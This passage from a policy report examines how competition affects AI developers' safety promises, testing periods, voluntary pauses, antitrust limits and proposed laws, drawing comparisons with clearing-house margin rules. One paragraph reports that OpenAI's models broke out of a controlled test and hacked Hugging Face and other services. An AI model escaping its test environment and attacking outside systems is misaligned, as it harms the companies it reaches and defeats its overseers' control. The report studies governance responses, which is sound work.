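Developers have also given up sales for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to about a dozen partners and then to around 40 more organizations, and in June expanded access to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post. Because Anthropic made this decision itself, rather than under a government order, it is evidence of what a company is willing to give up under competition.

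Outsiders also tested Mythos. According to an online profile titled *METR*, the model rediscovered four of five key ideas in an unpublished machine learning task, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR also found that Mythos judged ideas poorly and was too confident in its conclusions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the warnings about Mythos were "incredible marketing". He runs a competitor, but he has a point that a restricted release can also attract customers. Still, the restriction seems an expensive way to advertise, since Anthropic couldn't sell its strongest model to most of those customers.

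Anthropic's caution didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a similar model. Transformer reported that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse, and OpenAI offered a version to everyone the same month. OpenAI relied on the safeguards that AISI couldn't fully check to block dangerous requests. This fits Gan's model, in which one developer's restraint doesn't necessarily slow the others, but OpenAI may simply have trusted its safeguards more.

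OpenAI slowed down that summer after its models broke out of a controlled test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

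*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The pause is good evidence that competition doesn't always outweigh safety. But OpenAI acted after a public accident, and its own policy called for a pause in development once a model reached the level of hacking ability that Astra seemed to have. Clearing houses also raise margins after prices jump, so the harder test for both is how they act when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

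The pause was also limited. Most product work continued, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that it wasn't a development freeze. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the critical level, and released a version publicly 27 days later. The public version refused to write even a demonstration of a hacking attack, and the full version went first to a small group that included the US government. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, but 27 days is very short compared with the six months for GPT-4, a much weaker model.

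OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries needed tools to coordinate this kind of slowdown. His remark suggests that OpenAI's leaders feel competitive pressure, since coordination would matter much less if each company could easily slow down alone. It doesn't show that OpenAI had cut any particular test.

### How strong is the case against competition?

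The evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing is strong, though by exactly how much is uncertain. Competition was more likely than not one of the causes. The people involved gave it as the reason for o3's shorter testing, and neither automation nor a small step in capability explains why METR had so little time with a model that had improved faster than expected. But this evidence about the cause covers only one model at one company, and the account of the motive comes from anonymous sources.

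The evidence that competition kept reducing testing after 2025 is weaker. It consists mostly of what testers told Axios, and the few published testing periods are still one or two weeks. It's also unclear how much safety OpenAI lost by testing for less time. Some of its automated tests now cover far more cases than people could test in six months, but they can miss a jailbreak that human experts find in an afternoon.

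## Do developers keep their safety promises when rivals move ahead?

Developers only partly keep their safety promises when rivals move ahead, because some of the promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, although it doesn't appear to have done so. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. It gave competition as a main reason, although it said that no rival had yet tested the promise.

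In this report, a competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a developer's obligations depend on what its rivals do. The 99% margin standard has no such clause, because a clearing house must meet it whatever margins its rivals charge. The closest match in finance is the American rule that ties margins on stock futures to margins on stock options, so a cut in one market can become a reason to cut margins in the other.

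### OpenAI's four conditions

Under its framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that if it did so, it would:

1. rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed
2. publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment
3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
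4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

The public acknowledgement matters most to outsiders, because without it they might not know that OpenAI had cut its safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether the other three conditions are met.

The condition about overall risk doesn't prevent small increases from adding up. Suppose a rival's unfiltered model already creates a 5% chance a year of a serious attack, and removing one of OpenAI's filters would raise that to 5.2%. OpenAI could reasonably call the difference small. But if four more developers made the same calculation, the risk would reach 6%, and none of them would have increased it "meaningfully". The list also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

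OpenAI was still applying the framework's critical level in August 2026, when it slowed its work on Astra. That doesn't prove the competitor clause is still in force in its original form. If OpenAI had used the clause, it should have announced that, and there is no well-known case of it doing so.

The clause also covers only less careful rivals, but a careful but faster rival can create just as much pressure. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Anthropic was holding back a model with similar hacking ability, so OpenAI could hardly have argued that Anthropic's weak safeguards forced it to act.

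### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and the exception grew. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, traced its history. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the name of Anthropic's safety framework.)

| Version | How a rival's conduct could affect Anthropic's safeguards |
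|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It promises the strongest safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards too |

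Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to commit by default to strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did less. Its default commitments are now more modest, and it promises to go further only in certain circumstances.

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently voiced a similar concern, so the worry extends beyond Anthropic, but his remark doesn't amount to a competitor clause in DeepMind's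 own framework.

Anthropic had left its highest levels of safeguards largely undefined, so it could have kept the old promise and quietly defined them in a way that made compliance easy. It considered this but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A clearing house does roughly what Anthropic rejected when it keeps "99%" in its rulebook but lowers margins by assuming it can sell a defaulter's position faster.

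The new version of Anthropic's safety policy didn't lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic still promises to keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. It mostly gave up promises of future protection. For example, security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models is now a recommendation for the whole industry rather than a promise.

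### Buffers that Anthropic had already loosened

Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions directly affected safety buffers. Its first policy required a sixfold "scaling buffer" to leave room between current models and the next danger threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further development would affect its models, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine the right size for the buffer. It also doubled the longest interval between full rounds of tests, from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led it to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

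The same month, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the original policy. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk. An outsider would have had trouble noticing the missing buffer if the company hadn't reported it.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The same month, it activated the safeguards that included this standard. The company argued that the dangers these safeguards addressed didn't depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it.

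None of this proves that competition caused the changes. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each one, and some are convincing. A hurried test every three months could easily be worse than a thorough one every six. But a developer under competitive pressure could give the same reasons, and outsiders would need to know what the company discussed internally to tell the difference.

### What Anthropic promises now

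The current policy has an appendix on competitors with three commitments:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If all its closest rivals have strong safeguards.** It will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
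- **If one rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost.** It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

A developer that delays while its rivals keep going loses the lead that justified the delay. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to contain a risk. Its rivals would catch up after six months, and its commitment to delay would lapse with a third of the work unfinished. If Anthropic stopped considering its lead significant once it fell to, say, two months, the commitment would lapse after four months.

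The commitments also leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and only one rival has strong safeguards, neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its rivals are careful. A close race would probably look like this.

Anthropic has added some protection for such cases. If its decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it. It now states that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it doesn't promise to.

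Later revisions changed when the commitments to delay apply. Version 3.0 set the threshold for a highly capable model at the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. In July 2026, version 3.4 clarified that this meant the actual pace of progress. The threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress from getting any faster. That makes the threshold harder to reach, though Anthropic made the change because it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, 2026, according to Anthropic.

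On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared this with the system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier. There Anthropic wrote that the model itself didn't meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by July 15. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. When it is this uncertain whether a threshold has been met, honest people could disagree about whether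 a promise applies. Still, Anthropic did declare the threshold met, which counts against the suspicion that it was redefining the threshold to avoid it.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Williams and Freund initially reacted rather negatively, mainly because they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model in breach of a promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Anthropic probably won't face the same reaction if it reports that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the danger was serious.

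They also worried that some of the eleven other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's might cite its decision as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. That would be a race to the bottom in promises, even if no company had yet weakened its actual safeguards.

The critics also argue that if, as Anthropic says, no company can be careful alone without falling too far behind, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. They say it could also have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff.

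They ended up more positive than they began. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old exception would have let it go ahead anyway. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new risk reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed.

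Honesty is a good reason to change the promise, but a weaker reason to have no firm limit at all. Anthropic could have admitted that it wouldn't pause alone for a year and still promised to pause for, say, two months. A pause that short would have set it back much less than an open-ended one, and outsiders could easily have checked whether it kept its word.

### What happens when developers match each other

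Suppose two developers each start with 100 units of protection, and each promises only to match the other. One mistakenly concludes that its rival has cut back to 80, so it cuts its own safeguards to 80. The rival sees this real cut and matches it. When the first developer checks again, it finds its rival at 80. Both have kept their promises, but each has lost a fifth of its protection because of one mistake.

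Overestimating a rival's precautions would raise both developers' safety levels in the same way, but that mistake is less likely. Safety buffers are often undisclosed, and a cautious developer can't count precautions it doesn't know about. If each developer always misses a fifth of the other's precautions and matches only what it sees, both levels fall steadily, even though neither developer has given the other a real reason to cut back.

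Promising to be more protective than a rival can help, depending on the size of the promised margin. In the table, the developers take turns adjusting their safeguards. Each sets its safeguards above the level it sees in its rival by the promised margin, up to a maximum of 100.

| Promise | One mistake of 20 units, otherwise full visibility | A fifth always hidden: level after four moves | A fifth always hidden: level after ten moves |
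|---|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | Both end at 80 | 41 | 11 |
| Be 10% more protective | Both return to 100 | 60 | 28 |
| Be 25% more protective | Both stay at 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a 10% margin, developers can recover from an isolated mistake, but if they regularly underestimate each other, the margin only slows the decline. To stop the decline, the margin has to be at least as large as the underestimate. Recovery also depends on developers raising their safeguards again, which OpenAI's conditions don't require.

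Real developers would move more slowly than this, and OpenAI's clause allows a cut but doesn't require one. OpenAI also promises to confirm that the risks have changed, which should prevent some mistakes. But confirming a rival's safeguards is hard. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to GPT-5.5 before its release and still couldn't verify the final safeguards, and a competitor would normally see less.

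More developers also means more chances for one to misjudge another. If each developer has a 1% chance per year of wrongly concluding that any given rival has cut its safeguards, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years is about 10% with two developers and 63% with five.

Even perfect information doesn't help if one rival really is reckless. If that rival has 50 units of protection, every developer that promises to be 10% better can drop to 55. This promise keeps the others above the reckless rival, but that rival's level of protection still determines how low they can go.

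Under Anthropic's current commitments, a mistake about a rival won't make it lower its existing safeguards, but may keep it from adding new ones. If every developer waited for strong evidence that the others were careful before adopting expensive safeguards, they could all wait indefinitely, so one has to adopt them first and let the others see that it has.

### A voluntary delay

In November 2026, Anthropic tried slowing down first by postponing pretraining for its next major model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making sure the model behaves as intended). It moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. No particular incident prompted the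 delay, so it is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic wanted other companies to delay too. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. However, supporting guardrails demands less of a company than postponing a model.

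Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. That is encouraging for anyone who wants more such delays, but it also means this one didn't severely test what Anthropic would sacrifice.

Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives one reason why caution can benefit a developer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it's a plausible way for a visible safeguard to spread. It can't work for an undisclosed buffer, because recruits can't be attracted by a precaution they don't know about. Amodei also thinks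 this approach works best for the leading company, which can most easily wait.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

An agreement would solve much of the problem, since each company could slow down knowing that the others would too. In theory, even a believable announcement can sometimes prevent a race. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a court could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel.

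Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds regardless of the justification. The legal publication Lawfare warns that a detailed pact among AI developers about when to release products might fall into this group, because it resembles an agreement to limit output.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage more modest cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) writes that companies might avoid steps such as testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the public would benefit.

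Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

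On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve competing products more slowly. According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they built their case almost entirely from public statements. They allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

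Publicly welcoming a rival's proposal may not amount to agreeing to it, and weeks of talks about safety may not have produced any limit on speed. But the companies could owe a lot, because the plaintiffs want triple damages. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the companies would owe $360 million. Because the case relies on public statements, it also gives executives a reason to say less in public, but rivals can respond only to promises they know about.

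Critics doubt that the companies should get an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse", though it also proposed a way to structure safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position. That is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the terms alone, though the safety argument may still be right.

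Regulators could clarify the law without granting an exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could, for instance, announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as Lawfare has suggested. That would make it legally safer for companies to share test results or warn each other about a jailbreak. It would offer less protection to agreements to postpone a release, which would relieve the most competitive pressure.

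Even if an agreement were lawful, companies would have to be willing to sign it. Singapore's exchange refused to adopt Osaka's rules because it was gaining business from the difference. AI companies that are catching up could have a similar reason to refuse, unless their fear of the danger outweighs their desire to lead.

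## Could the law set a minimum for AI safety buffers?

The law could set a minimum, but almost no law does yet. California, New York and Illinois make AI developers publish their safety policies. The European Union expects a "safety margin" but lets each developer decide how large it should be. Of the three main proposals in the US Congress in December 2026, only the draft SAFE AI Act would clearly have the government set the level of safety.

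An AI developer might use a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. A law could make the developer publish its policy on filters. It could also require a procedure, such as measuring how many dangerous requests get through and letting an outsider check the figure. Or it could fix a level of safety, such as allowing no more than one dangerous request in 400 to get through. Only a fixed level works like a margin floor, because a developer could meet the first two requirements with a filter that misses one dangerous request in 20.

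| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly fixes | Who decides how safe is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publication | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publication | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Publication, plus yearly audits from 2028 | The developer |
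| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force, but the Code is voluntary | Procedure | The developer, which must explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Publication and procedure | Mostly the developer, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Procedure (approval before release) | A regulator, model by model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Level of safety | A regulator, through general standards |

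### State laws and the reason to promise less

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

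The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. This improves on purely voluntary frameworks, since California can now fine developers for breaking their own frameworks.

But a developer that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose a company normally tests its models for 30 days but wants to be able to release one after 10 if a rival gets ahead. If it promises "at least 30 days" in its framework, it could be fined for releasing early. By promising only "adequate testing", it can keep the 30 days as an undisclosed buffer and drop it whenever it likes.

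How much this matters will depend on whether California accepts such vague wording. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how the state is carrying out SB 53, expects its choices to affect AI governance well beyond California. Other governments are likely to face the same problem, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

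### The EU's unspecified safety margin

The EU's AI Act has special obligations for the developers of the most advanced models, and the Code of Practice sets out one way of meeting them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. A developer that signs it agrees to:

1. define measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached
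2. describe the safeguards that each tier would require
3. judge whether the model's risks are acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin"
4. proceed only if they are, and otherwise add safeguards or hold the model back, then assess it again

The Code requires a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated what it can do, and the safeguards may fail. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", and the Code gives no figure or formula for it. A similar rule for clearing houses would make them collect appropriate margin but omit the 99% requirement.

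Suppose two developers both consider a model dangerous at a score of 60. One adds safeguards at 50 and the other at 58, and each writes a careful explanation. The AI Office might suspect that two points are too few, but the Code doesn't say how many would be enough. It does require the margin to take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If the second developer's earlier estimates were wrong by eight points on average, it would have trouble defending a margin of two. This requirement is the closest the Code comes to the back-testing that clearing houses do every day.

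Before releasing a model, a developer must also normally send the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and gives details of the safety margin. The developer can redact only what national security law requires. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report at least every six months. The office could therefore notice a shrinking margin that the public can't see, much as supervisors would learn the size of a clearing house's overrides under the international proposals.

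Some of a developer's obligations under the Code depend on what other developers do. Many of the Code's measures call for "state-of-the-art" methods, so when one company develops a better test, others may have to adopt it. If all of them let their methods slip, the standard might slip too. The Code also exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it means one company can end another's legal duty to protect a model by publishing a more capable one.

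CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this part of the Code as a minimum standard of practice. It does set a minimum for the steps a developer must take, but not for how much safety those steps must produce.

### How OpenAI meets these duties

OpenAI keeps separate documents for its legal duties and its own policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that its older Preparedness Framework would still contain the practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

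The legal document closely follows the Code on the safety margin. OpenAI says that it applies "appropriate safety margins" but gives no number. Its one concrete example is that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That is a real buffer and possibly an expensive one, but OpenAI describes it as past practice and does not commit to continuing it. If OpenAI stopped, a regulator would have to show that the remaining margin was no longer appropriate.

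Some of its other wording is slightly looser than the Code's. The Code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update if, among other things, the model's capabilities haven't changed. OpenAI lets itself skip the update if they haven't "materially" changed. The Code also requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, such as covert attempts to sway an election. OpenAI has three tiers each for hacking, for biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. The full version sent to the AI Office may include more detail.

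OpenAI openly keeps its stricter practices in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. A company that had to make every extra precaution legally binding might well take fewer of them. But keeping the documents separate means the law protects only the baseline. OpenAI promises to publish and justify any material change to the legal document within 30 days, but that promise doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework.

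The arrangement does have one advantage when rivals are careless. The competitor clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the legal document. OpenAI could use the clause to drop safeguards that go beyond the legal baseline, but regulators would still require it to meet that baseline.

### Three proposals in Congress and an informal veto

The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, would have required safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Three House members released their draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next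 day, according to Targeted News Service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could use its blocking power under FRONTIER to stop an obvious danger, but that power wouldn't set a minimum safety buffer, because an official would have to decide whether to act in each case.

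MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Whether this amounts to a minimum depends on the test for approval. A fixed standard would set one, because a developer couldn't gain anything by falling below it, but a regulator free to judge each case might accept weaker safeguards when it was worried about falling behind another country.

Approval also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a release gate would be limited by the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. If CAISI could examine ten models a year thoroughly and developers submitted 30, it would have to delay most of them or give each a third of the attention it needed. The institute thought government assessments might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since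 there are only about five leading developers.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting a true minimum. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test each model before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. This limit would resemble Osaka's daily price limits more than margin, because those price limits kept losses from exceeding the collateral held against them.

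However, the regulator would still have to write the standards. If it required only "adequate safeguards", it would have the same problem as the EU, and there would be no minimum until the standard named something measurable. Most of the act's provisions would also not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months.

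Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She means that states could adopt stronger protections. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

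The government already controls some releases informally. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, and Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize it. The White House has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

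This kind of control can restrain competition, because an official can hold back both a developer and its rival. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the required level of safety is rising or falling, and developers can't tell in advance how much testing will be enough.

### A minimum testing period

Three hypothetical rules, modeled on margin regulation, illustrate what a measurable minimum might involve. The first would give outside testers at least 30 days with the final version of a model before its release. It resembles the American rule that stops clearing houses from assuming they can sell a defaulter's positions in less and less time.

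A regulator could easily check the dates, but that wouldn't be enough. Suppose each attempt at a test task uses 10 million tokens. A tester who can use 2 million tokens a minute could run 8,640 attempts in 30 days. If the developer capped use at 50,000 tokens a minute, the tester could run only 216. The developer would have complied with the rule while allowing a fortieth of the testing, so the rule would need to set a minimum number of tokens per minute as well as a minimum time.

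Late changes are harder to handle. If every change restarted the waiting period, a developer that found a flaw on day 29 would have to wait another month or leave the flaw in. If no change did, a developer could have one model tested and release another. A reasonable compromise might be a short retest for changes that only add safeguards and a full one for everything else, though developers would then argue about which changes qualify for the short retest.

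The rule would remove the advantage of testing for less than 30 days. It wouldn't protect longer testing, so a company that used to test for 60 days might cut back to the minimum, as brokers could with margins on stock futures.

### A trigger below the danger threshold

The second rule would require developers to add safeguards before a model's score reaches the dangerous level. The less accurate the test, the lower the score at which safeguards would be required. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer was an early attempt at something similar.

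Suppose a model is dangerous at 60, and the test's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Using the same 99% standard as for margin, the trigger would be:

60 − 2.326 × 5 ≈ 48.4

A model whose true level is exactly 60 would then score below the trigger only 1% of the time. With a trigger of 60, it would score below half the time and the safeguards would not apply.

The regulator would need to know the score, the threshold and the size of the error, and a developer could skew all three. If the developer claimed an error of 2 points instead of 5, the trigger would rise from 48.4 to 55.3, and the chance of missing the dangerous model would rise from 1% to about 18%. The developer could also try less hard to draw out what the model can do. If that lowered scores by 10 points, even the correct trigger of 48.4 would miss the model about 37% of the time.

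The rule would work better if someone other than the developer ran the test and estimated its error, but it would still suit some dangers much better than others. METR's two estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle differed more than twentyfold, and no sensible buffer below a threshold can cover that much uncertainty. In such cases, the regulator would have to require the safeguards by default until someone devised a better test.

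### No relaxing just because nothing has gone wrong

A third rule could adapt the EU's ten-year floor on margins. A developer could not reduce a safeguard below its strongest level of the past three years merely because there had been no recent accident. To go lower, it would need new evidence about the danger itself or a replacement safeguard that worked at least as well.

A period without attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary. Suppose a filter lowers the chance of a serious attack from 10% a year to 1%. The chance of two years without an attack is 98% with the filter and 81% without it. A developer that removed the filter would probably see no serious attack for two years and might conclude that removing it had been right.

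To apply a legal minimum, a regulator would need a list of each developer's safeguards and regular measurements of how well they work, such as how many dangerous requests get past the filters in a standard test. Some of the requests should be new to the developer, so that it can't tune its filters to the test.

A developer could most easily get around the rule by giving a different reason. It could nearly always find one, since filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate research, and the reason might be true. A regulator would need expertise to judge these reasons.

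A developer could also weaken a filter a little at a time. If a filter missed 1% of dangerous requests and each of ten updates raised the miss rate by a tenth, it would end up missing 2.6%. Comparing each version with the best one from the past three years, not just the previous one, would catch this.

### Making developers pay for harm instead

Liability would spare regulators from choosing a minimum buffer. If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they could use what they know about their own systems to decide how much testing is worthwhile. How much they had to pay would matter, because Choi and colleagues found that making a firm pay for all the harm can keep useful products off the market.

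The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) identify a different problem, which is that regulators can't observe how likely a developer thinks an accident is. A tax on harm works through what the developer expects to pay, which depends on that belief.

Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion and, for simplicity, that this is also its whole benefit to society. An accident would cost $20 billion, and the chance of one is 10% on the best evidence. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the developer shouldn't release the model. But if the developer believes the chance is only 2%, it expects to pay $400 million in tax and releases the model.

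If the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, it could fix this by setting the tax at more than two and a half times the harm. But if a tax that high applied to everyone and came to more than $50 billion, it would stop a realistic developer from releasing a model that really does have a 2% risk. Asking developers what they believe wouldn't help much, because each would have a reason to give whichever answer lowered its tax.

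As a remedy, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose testing models before deciding whether to release them more widely. Suppose the test in the example catches nine out of ten dangerous models. If the model passes, the realistic estimate of the risk falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and the developer's own estimate falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The estimates still differ, but releasing the model is worthwhile on either one. If the model fails, the regulator can stop the release without knowing what the developer believed.

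*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the three economists' 2023 working paper, found that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. So the case for liability is partly a case for requiring a minimum amount of testing.

Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a serious problem, because a developer, like a clearing house, can lose only what it has. Victims may also be unable to prove which model a criminal used.

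The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability seems to fit cases where a model breaks into another company's systems on its own, but it fits less well when a person uses a model to plan an attack.

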